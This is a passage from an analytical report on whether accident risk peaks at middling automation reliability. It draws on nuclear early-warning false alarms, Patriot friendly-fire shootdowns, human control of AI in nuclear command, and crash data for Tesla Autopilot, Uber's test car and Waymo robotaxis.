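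The market access rule therefore remains the main protection against a broker's runaway orders. In June 2026, the SEC proposed repealing other major rules about how share orders move between exchanges. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026) describes the proposal's changes to the market access rule as conforming amendments, which would update its references to the repealed rules.

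Firms have not always followed the rule. A year after the Knight accident, a configuration error at Goldman Sachs sent out mistaken orders for options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell shares at a set price. About 1.5 million contracts were traded within minutes of the market opening, though the exchanges later cancelled or repriced many of the trades. The SEC found that Goldman's controls for keeping orders within its financial limits were also deficient. FINRA, the industry's own regulator, has since found other firms with unreasonable limits, and some that relied on outside suppliers' controls without understanding how they worked (*Market Access Rule*).

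## What do false alarms in nuclear early-warning systems show?

Knight's router could trade with the firm's money without human approval, but a nuclear early-warning system only reports that missiles seem to be on their way, and people decide what to do. If they believed a false report and fired back, they could cause a catastrophe. Warning systems produced false reports in the United States in 1979 and 1980 and in the Soviet Union in 1983, and each time people rejected them within minutes.

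### How early warning works

The American system used satellites to detect the heat of a missile's engine, then radars to track the missile itself, so a natural event that caused a false reading in one would probably not cause one in the other. Computers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado, combined the data. They sent the results to the Pentagon, its backup command post, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

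A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. One fired from a submarine near the coast might leave only three to seven minutes of warning, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents. In October 1979, a radar registered a falling piece of a rocket as a submarine's missile off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how William Odom, a White House military aide, took the call and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

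Most signals never reached the White House. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported that duty officers held 3,703 routine conference calls between January 1979 and June 1980, and 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four became "threat assessment conferences", which bring in more senior officers. The next level, which would have brought in the president, had never been used.

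### November 1979: a simulated attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. NORAD was testing software that simulated one, and the simulated data had somehow reached the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but there was no money for it. After the alarm it got a separate test centre, which cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit by the US General Accounting Office.

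Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine missiles, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites had detected no launches. It took less than six minutes to establish that the attack was not real.

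By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president. Accounts disagree about whether nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown wrote that none did, but Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert. Brown wrote his memo closer to the events, but he also had reason to reassure the president.

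Sources disagree about when the best-known story about these alarms took place. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates the calls to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to June 1980. The figure of 2,200 fits June better, because that month's fault put 2s in place of zeros.

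### June 1980: the failed chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a 46-cent chip apparently began changing some of the zeros to 2s.

At about 2.26 a.m., SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later the Pentagon's screen showed an attack too.

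Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had rejected the data within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a plausible attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD could not see the false messages because it had no display of what it was sending.

The response continued even after everyone had stopped believing the warning. A Pentagon officer called a threat assessment conference to make sure all the command posts knew there was no attack. This set off the conference's own emergency routine, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

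Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. SAC's crews started their engines again, even though the system had just failed, because SAC's rules required the duty officer to alert them at any indication of an attack, whether he believed it or not. Afterwards, SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should check NORAD's warning against the sensors before alerting the crews. NORAD also stopped using blank attack warnings to test its communication lines.

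### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

In 1983, Soviet radars could give about 15 minutes' warning of an American attack, and new satellites might extend this to 30. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the satellite system's computer reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the satellite detected sunlight reflected from high clouds above a missile base in Montana. The satellite's designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray light. But near the equinox, the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors.

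Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reported that the alarm was false. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives Petrov's reasons. The satellite's visual picture did not confirm a launch, and a surprise attack seemed unlikely even at a tense time. Petrov also thought the United States would start a war with far more than five missiles, and he knew the system was new and false alarms happened.

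Podvig thinks the danger of nuclear war in the Petrov incident has been "somewhat exaggerated", although Petrov is often said to have prevented one. The alarm probably reached the General Staff automatically, but there is no evidence that anyone there was preparing to act on it. At most, Soviet leaders would have issued a "preliminary command", which made it possible to transmit a launch order but did not order a launch. They would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig relies mainly on memoirs and interviews because hardly any documents are available, but these sources suggest that Petrov was not the only safeguard.

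### How likely is an alarm to be real?

Petrov and the American officers had good reason to be sceptical before they looked at any other evidence, because real attacks are so rare. The chance that an alarm is real is approximately:

*a* × *d* ÷ (*a* × *d* + *f*)

where *a* is the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* is the chance that the system detects it, and *f* is the chance of a false alarm that day.

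Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of an attack each day, and the system detects 99 per cent of attacks. Over a billion days, it would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks. If it also raised one false alarm every 1,000 days, it would raise a million false alarms, and only about 0.1 per cent of all alarms would be real. With one false alarm every 100,000 days, it would raise 10,000, and about 9 per cent of all alarms would be real.

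| False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 days | 0.1% | 50% |
| One per 100,000 days | 9% | 99% |
| One per million days | 50% | 99.9% |
| One per 10 million days | 91% | 99.99% |

The last column is for a crisis, when the daily chance of an attack is assumed to rise to one in 1,000. An alarm that officers should almost certainly dismiss on a quiet day could then have an even chance of being real.

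The American system was much less reliable than any in the table. There were four threat assessment conferences in 18 months, or about one every 137 days. If the daily chance of attack were one in a million, only about one such alarm in 7,400 would be real.

A second sensor can remove much of this uncertainty. Suppose the first system has one false alarm per 100,000 days, so an alarm has a 9 per cent chance of being real. If an independent sensor that would detect 99 per cent of attacks shows nothing, that chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. This is roughly what happened in 1979 and 1980, when working satellites and radars showed no attack.

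### Does a better system make a mistaken launch more likely?

People should believe a more reliable warning system more readily, which makes each false alarm more dangerous, but the system also produces fewer of them. If false alarms become 100 times rarer, mistaken launches become more common only if leaders become more than 100 times as likely to act on each one.

In the example, the chance that an alarm is real rises about 91-fold when false alarms fall from one per 1,000 days to one per 100,000. If leaders' willingness to launch rises in proportion, the total risk of a mistaken launch falls by about 9 per cent, with no peak in between.

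However, launching is an all-or-nothing decision. Suppose leaders ignore any alarm that is probably false and launch in response to any that is probably real. They never launch by mistake while the system has one false alarm per 1,000 or 100,000 days. But once false alarms become slightly rarer than one per million days, the leaders act on every one and launch by mistake about once every 2,800 years. As false alarms become rarer still, so do mistaken launches.

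This is the kind of peak that the dangerous-middle reply predicts, and it occurs even though the leaders judge the odds correctly. Its height depends on how sure they want to be before they launch. If they launched whenever an alarm had more than a 5 per cent chance of being real, mistaken launches would peak at about one every 146 years. The experiments on automation bias suggest that overtrust is likely, and it would have a similar effect.

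Podvig provides some evidence that distrust of warning systems protects people. Soviet operators knew that their systems were unreliable, and they tended to interpret strange signals as malfunctions. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake.

None of this shows that the danger grew as warning systems improved. Showing that would require knowing how willing leaders were to act on alarms at different levels of reliability, and no leader has ever ordered a nuclear launch because of an alarm.

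### Safeguards and luck

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, and that people had correctly judged the false information produced by the machines. Brown also trusted "human safeguards". He told Carter that there might be more false alarms but "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". But the GAO, the government's auditor, told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

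The political scientist Scott Sagan examined these alarms in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found that the history of American nuclear weapons fitted Perrow's theory of normal accidents better than the more optimistic view of the Berkeley researchers who studied aircraft carriers. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the alarms could have turned out worse if they had come during a political crisis or while the Soviet Union was testing missiles.

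During the false alarm of 3 June 1980, a sensor could also have picked up a possible threat, giving the officers a real signal alongside the false ones from the chip. This was unlikely but far from impossible. In the first half of 1980, American sensors picked up a possible threat about once every two and a half days. If these detections were spread evenly, the chance of one occurring in any given half-hour, about the length of the alarm, was a little under 1 per cent.

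Sagan describes a similar false alarm during the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 28 October 1962, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida. The operators were running a test tape of a simulated attack just as a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. NORAD learned that the warning was false when there was no explosion.

Sagan also criticises officials for blaming a cheap chip or a misplaced tape instead of the system's design. In March 1980, NORAD's commander reported that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repeat of the November alarm. Three more false alarms followed within three months, counting a brief one on 28 May. These had a different cause, so the safeguards may have prevented a repeat as he promised, but they had not made the whole system reliable.

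The cross-checks worked, as the optimists say, but a few successes are weak evidence that they always would. Even if the chance of each of the four threat assessment conferences going on to the next level had been one in ten, there would have been a 66 per cent chance that none did.

The reasons for doubt also differed each time. Petrov's reasoning about five missiles would not have helped in November 1979, when the screens showed an attack as large as a real one might be. In June 1980, the missile numbers looked wrong and differed between command posts, and the sensors showed no attack. If the fault had sent the same plausible number to every command post, the sensors would have been the only reason for doubt.

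These alarms weaken the causal version of the competence argument, because they show how a simple fault could contribute to a catastrophe without any planning by the machine. They don't show that such a catastrophe was likely, since a mistaken launch would have required people to believe the warning, ignore the sensors that contradicted it, and give the order in time.

### The Patriot shootdowns

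People had less chance to correct errors by the Patriot, an American air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In March, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar and shot the plane down, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

In automatic mode, a Patriot missile battery fires unless its operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, traces this mode to Safeguard, a system designed to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, where there were many friendly aircraft, and Hawley says its software could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

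When the army first deployed Patriot, it advised against using automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles that left too little time for manual control. Hawley thinks the army's pride in this performance led to complacency and "unwarranted trust" in automatic mode. He warned about this in 1992, without success.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders tried to add a human check by keeping the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so one fired.

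The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense department, found that operators had been trained to trust the software. It also blamed the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft, which had already performed badly in exercises, and poor communication between air defence systems. The Register (2004) quotes a British finding that inexperienced troops had relied heavily on technology and lacked some of the equipment they needed to recognise the Tornado.

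The rarity of real threats made the problem worse, as it does in nuclear warning. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. The two friendly aircraft it shot down made up 18 per cent of its 11 engagements, even though this was only one mistake in about 20,000 sorties.

The Patriot missile system is better evidence than the nuclear alarms that accident risk peaks at middling reliability, because the army gave the system more autonomy after it appeared to succeed. But Hawley doesn't show that Patriot had become better at telling friendly aircraft from missiles. The army may have mistaken success at one task for reliability at another. The accidents also killed three people, far fewer than a catastrophe would.

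The main difference from the nuclear cases is that the Patriot system fired if its crew hesitated, whereas an American or Soviet officer who hesitated would not have launched anything. The nuclear officers also had other sources of information, while the Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

### AI in nuclear command

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions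 on nuclear weapons.

Russia did not join the 2022 or 2024 statements. Podvig reports that Soviet planners in the 1980s discussed a system that might retaliate automatically if an attack killed the leadership, but that it never operated this way. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use after "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig thinks this may be meant partly to keep an attacker uncertain, and doubts that launching on warning has become Russia's preferred option.

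These commitments leave room for AI that analyses warning data. In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI could help commanders make decisions but must never make the decisions for them. The agreement between Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 commitment also covers the information behind that decision, but does not specify how much of the analysis a machine may do.

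Keeping a person in charge is a weak safeguard if that person has no way to check the machine. In 1979 and 1980, officers could compare NORAD's warning with data straight from the sensors. If an AI combined the satellite and radar data into a single assessment, and officers saw only that, they would lose this check. In the earlier example, officers who couldn't check a second sensor would put the chance that the alarm was real at 9 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. The AI might be better than any officer at interpreting the data, but officers would still need to see the separate readings to notice when it was wrong.

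## Does driving automation become safer again once it is reliable enough?

If accident risk peaks at middling reliability, it must fall again once a machine is reliable enough. Driving is a good place to test this, because cars with very different amounts of automation share the roads and the authorities count their crashes. Arbital's story about the 99.99 per cent car also uses driving as its example.

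### Who does the driving

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels, mainly by what the person in the car still has to do:

- Levels 0 and 1: the driver drives. The car may give warnings, brake in an emergency, or help with either steering or speed.
- Level 2: the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver supervises and must be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla's Autopilot is an example.
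- Level 3: the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver must take over when it asks.
- Level 4: the car needs no driver in certain conditions, such as within a particular city. Waymo's robotaxis are at this level.
- Level 5: the car needs no driver anywhere.

Level 3 cars are very rare and Level 5 cars do not exist, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers.

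The levels of driving automation describe how people and machines divide the work, not how reliable the machines are. In practice the two are linked, because a company that removes the driver needs a car that seldom makes mistakes.

### Google's highway trials

Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, originally planned to sell something like Level 2. In autumn 2012 it lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees outside the project for the motorway part of their commute. According to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), the volunteers signed a promise to pay attention all the time and knew they were on camera. Within weeks, one of them turned round to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone from while the car was travelling at 65 mph.

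*Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) describes videos from 2013 in which employees put on makeup, used their phones and slept while their cars travelled at up to 56 mph. Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said that a couple of days after the nap, the company gave up on features that needed a driver to take over.

Waking the driver with an alarm would not have solved the problem. In a government study that Google cited, some people took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control, long enough to travel more than a quarter of a mile at motorway speed. They might then need more time to understand the traffic around them. Google therefore skipped the middle levels of automation, much as Young and Stanton recommend in their cliff-edge principle.

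The trials are good evidence that ordinary people can stop supervising a car within weeks, even when they have promised to keep watching and know they are being filmed. They are weaker evidence for the dangerous-middle reply as a whole, because Google published no figures and no volunteers tried a less reliable version for comparison. The account also favors Google's commercial interests, since the company went on to sell driverless rides.

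### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how both the car and its operator failed.

The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. Its software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict where she was going. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a marked crossing.

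The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before responding, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. By then the car could not stop in time, and Uber had chosen not to let it brake hard when braking would only make a crash less severe.

The operator was streaming a video on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start braking in time.

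Uber had also removed other safeguards. Five months earlier it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the cameras facing the operators. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because of possible radar interference. Later tests suggested that an ordinary Volvo of the same model might have avoided the woman, or at least hit her at a lower speed.

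The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency. It also wrote that the better an automated system is, the more likely its operator is to become complacent and miss a failure.

But Uber's car was not very reliable. The New York Times reported that month that the company was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles between operator interventions. If frequent failures keep people alert, this operator should have been watching the road. Perhaps the route had become monotonous, since Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times, or perhaps she would have watched her phone in any car. Either way, the crash is evidence against the assumption that people supervise unreliable machines well, and so is some of the laboratory work on vigilance.

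### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver supervises. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates road safety in the United States, closed a long investigation of it in April 2024. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, for example because they lacked data or another driver was at fault. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

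- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left a slippery road.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering, apparently by accident.

The frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could work out how long it had been visible. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with records of the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

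Some drivers crashed while satisfying Tesla's checks on their attention. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did much of the driving but too little to keep drivers engaged, which made Tesla an outlier among the manufacturers the agency compared. If a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, whereas rival systems paused and resumed. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged people to trust the system too much. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings, and NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

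These findings show that people overtrusted Autopilot and that some died as a result, but not that using it was more dangerous than driving without it. Inattentive people crash ordinary cars too, and NHTSA had no reliable crash rate for Autopilot because Tesla mostly received data only on crashes that set off an airbag or similar device. Airbags deploy in 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police.

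The comparison with other manufacturers also suggests that drivers' attention depends on more than the system's reliability. Two systems could make equally few mistakes and still have very different accident rates if only one of them makes its driver watch the road.

### How safe are driverless cars?

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

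| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals on graphs and assumes that crashes follow a Poisson distribution. The intervals above make the same assumption about the number of crashes implied by Waymo's rates, and they treat the human rates as exact. The last interval is wide because Waymo's cars had only three crashes of that kind, where human drivers would have had about 58.

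The human benchmark comes from police reports and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves out freeways. It also raises the human injury rate because about 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74 per cent lower than the human rate.

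Waymo cars often drive empty, so fewer people can get hurt in a crash. Nearly half of the company's miles in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The empty cars probably account for little of the difference, because airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes, and Waymo notes that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

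The company has an interest in these figures, but other researchers have reached similar conclusions. IIHS examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, it was 4 per cent higher.

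Insurance claims are further evidence of this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than for people driving recent models, which often have modern driver assistance.

Nobody can yet say much about deaths alone, because 271 million miles is too few. Americans have roughly one road death per 80 million miles, so they would normally have only three or four over that distance. Even with no deaths, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper bound at one per 90 million miles, only slightly below the human average.

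### What driverless cars still get wrong

Several of Waymo's failures in 2026 involved situations that most people handle easily:

- In April, an empty car drove into a flooded section of road after slowing down but not stopping. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports.
- In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars after at least 13 incidents in which they drove into closed freeway construction zones, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026).
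- In November, California barred the cars from its freeways because they had again entered construction zones, and Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the country. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes this and a separate recall over how the cars respond to police officers directing traffic.
- Regulators are also investigating cars that passed stopped school buses. Waymo had updated its software in late 2025 to prevent this, but most of the violations came afterwards.

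A Waymo car also struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January. The child had run out from behind a parked vehicle, and Waymo says its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Two federal agencies are investigating.

The crash rates are still lower despite these incidents, since they already include any injuries the incidents caused on ordinary streets. But Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways, so it doesn't measure how safe the cars are on the roads California barred them from. The failures also fit Cook's suggestion that errors become stranger as they become rarer.

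### Is there a peak?

If accident risk peaks at middling reliability, supervised automation should cause more harm than no automation, but there is no convincing evidence that it does. The president of IIHS called it "a convenience feature", and IIHS (2024) found little evidence that it prevents crashes either.

The study behind that remark, *Convenience or safety system* (2024), examined crash rates for Nissan and BMW models. BMWs with partial automation did not crash significantly less often than those with only a system to stop them drifting out of their lane. Nissans with partial automation crashed less often on the motorways it was designed for, but also on slow roads where drivers would rarely use it, so the automation may not have been the reason. HLDI, IIHS's sister organisation, had earlier analysed insurance losses and taken Nissan's results as early evidence that the system prevented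 crashes.

Studies like these could miss a moderate increase in crash risk, because they compare cars that have the system with cars that don't, and drivers use it only some of the time. If drivers used it for 10 per cent of their miles and it raised the crash rate on those miles by 50 per cent, total crashes would rise by only 5 per cent.

The most direct evidence of harm is a disputed calculation about early Teslas. In 2017, NHTSA reported that the rate of crashes in which airbags deployed fell by almost 40 per cent after Tesla introduced automatic steering. Two years later, the consultancy Quality Control Systems pointed out that most of the cars had incomplete mileage records. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the rate had risen by 59 per cent. But these were only about an eighth of the cars and may not have been typical, and the data did not show whether automatic steering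 was on at the time of a crash.

So as driving automation becomes more reliable, accident risk seems to stay roughly level and then fall steeply, rather than peak in the middle. Even this pattern may have little to do with reliability, because supervised and driverless cars differ in many other ways. Drivers use Tesla's Autopilot largely on motorways, while Waymo's safety figures cover city streets. Waymo's cars carry laser sensors and radar as well as cameras, whereas Tesla has relied mainly on cameras. Waymo also owns and maintains its cars and can keep them off the road in bad weather. Companies must report crashes of driverless cars under stricter rules than crashes of supervised ones, but only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

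A fairer test would compare the same cars on the same streets with and without a supervisor. The IIHS data include 25 police-reportable crashes of Waymo cars under supervision, but the institute calculated a crash rate only for the driverless cars. Even a comparison on the same streets could mislead, because companies tend to put supervisors in cars that are running new software or driving on roads that are new to the system.

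Waymo's own figures also show no rise and fall in risk as its cars improved. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison after 7.1 million driverless miles that found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. The reduction was almost the same 264 million miles later, after the company had expanded to other cities and changed its software. But the data contain few miles from unreliable driverless cars, because Waymo's cars had to be fairly reliable before it could remove the driver, and California suspended its rival Cruise's driverless permits in 2023.

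We would expect a very reliable machine to have a low crash rate, as Waymo's cars do, whether the dangerous-middle reply is right or every improvement in reliability makes people safer. Only a rise in harm at some earlier stage would favour the reply, and the evidence is weakest for that rise.

The benchmark does show the level of reliability at which any peak in driving risk would have to end. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have about one injury crash every 265,000 miles. If a supervised car would have one every 50,000 miles without intervention, its driver must prevent at least 81 per cent of those crashes to make it as safe as an ordinary car. Once the car would have only one every 265,000 miles, it is as safe even if the driver prevents none. Waymo's cars average about 1.5 million miles between injury crashes, so they are well past that point.

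### What is special about driving

Driving provides frequent feedback. Waymo completed about 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026, so a fault that showed up once in 100,000 rides would appear about 15 times in a month. Many faults can also be noticed before they hurt anyone. For example, none of the incidents behind the November recall over closed freeway lanes involved a collision or an injury. A nuclear early-warning system, by contrast, might go years without an alarm serious enough to show how well it works.

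The harm from each error is limited as well, since a car crash rarely kills more than a few people. All of Waymo's cars can share a software fault, but they usually meet the flooded road or closed lane that exposes it one at a time. In April, Waymo added restrictions across its fleet on the same day that the car entered the flood. Shared faults can still affect many cars at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left many Waymo cars stuck at dead traffic lights, blocking streets. A fault shared by the controllers of a power grid could do more harm by causing a blackout.

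Driving automation can test only half of the dangerous-middle reply, because the stakes per error stay roughly constant. It can show whether drivers become complacent, but not what happens when people give a machine control of something far more important because it has become more reliable. Waymo's move onto freeways was a small step in that direction, and it exposed a fault that the company had still not fixed months after the first recall.

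Finally, regulators can compare driverless cars with human drivers. IIHS had records covering about 222 billion miles of human driving, enough to estimate a normal crash rate in each city. Blackouts that last for weeks are too rare to give a comparable rate for running a national power grid. An AI could run a grid for ten years without causing one, and by the 3/*n* rule its true rate might still be as high as one every three or four years.
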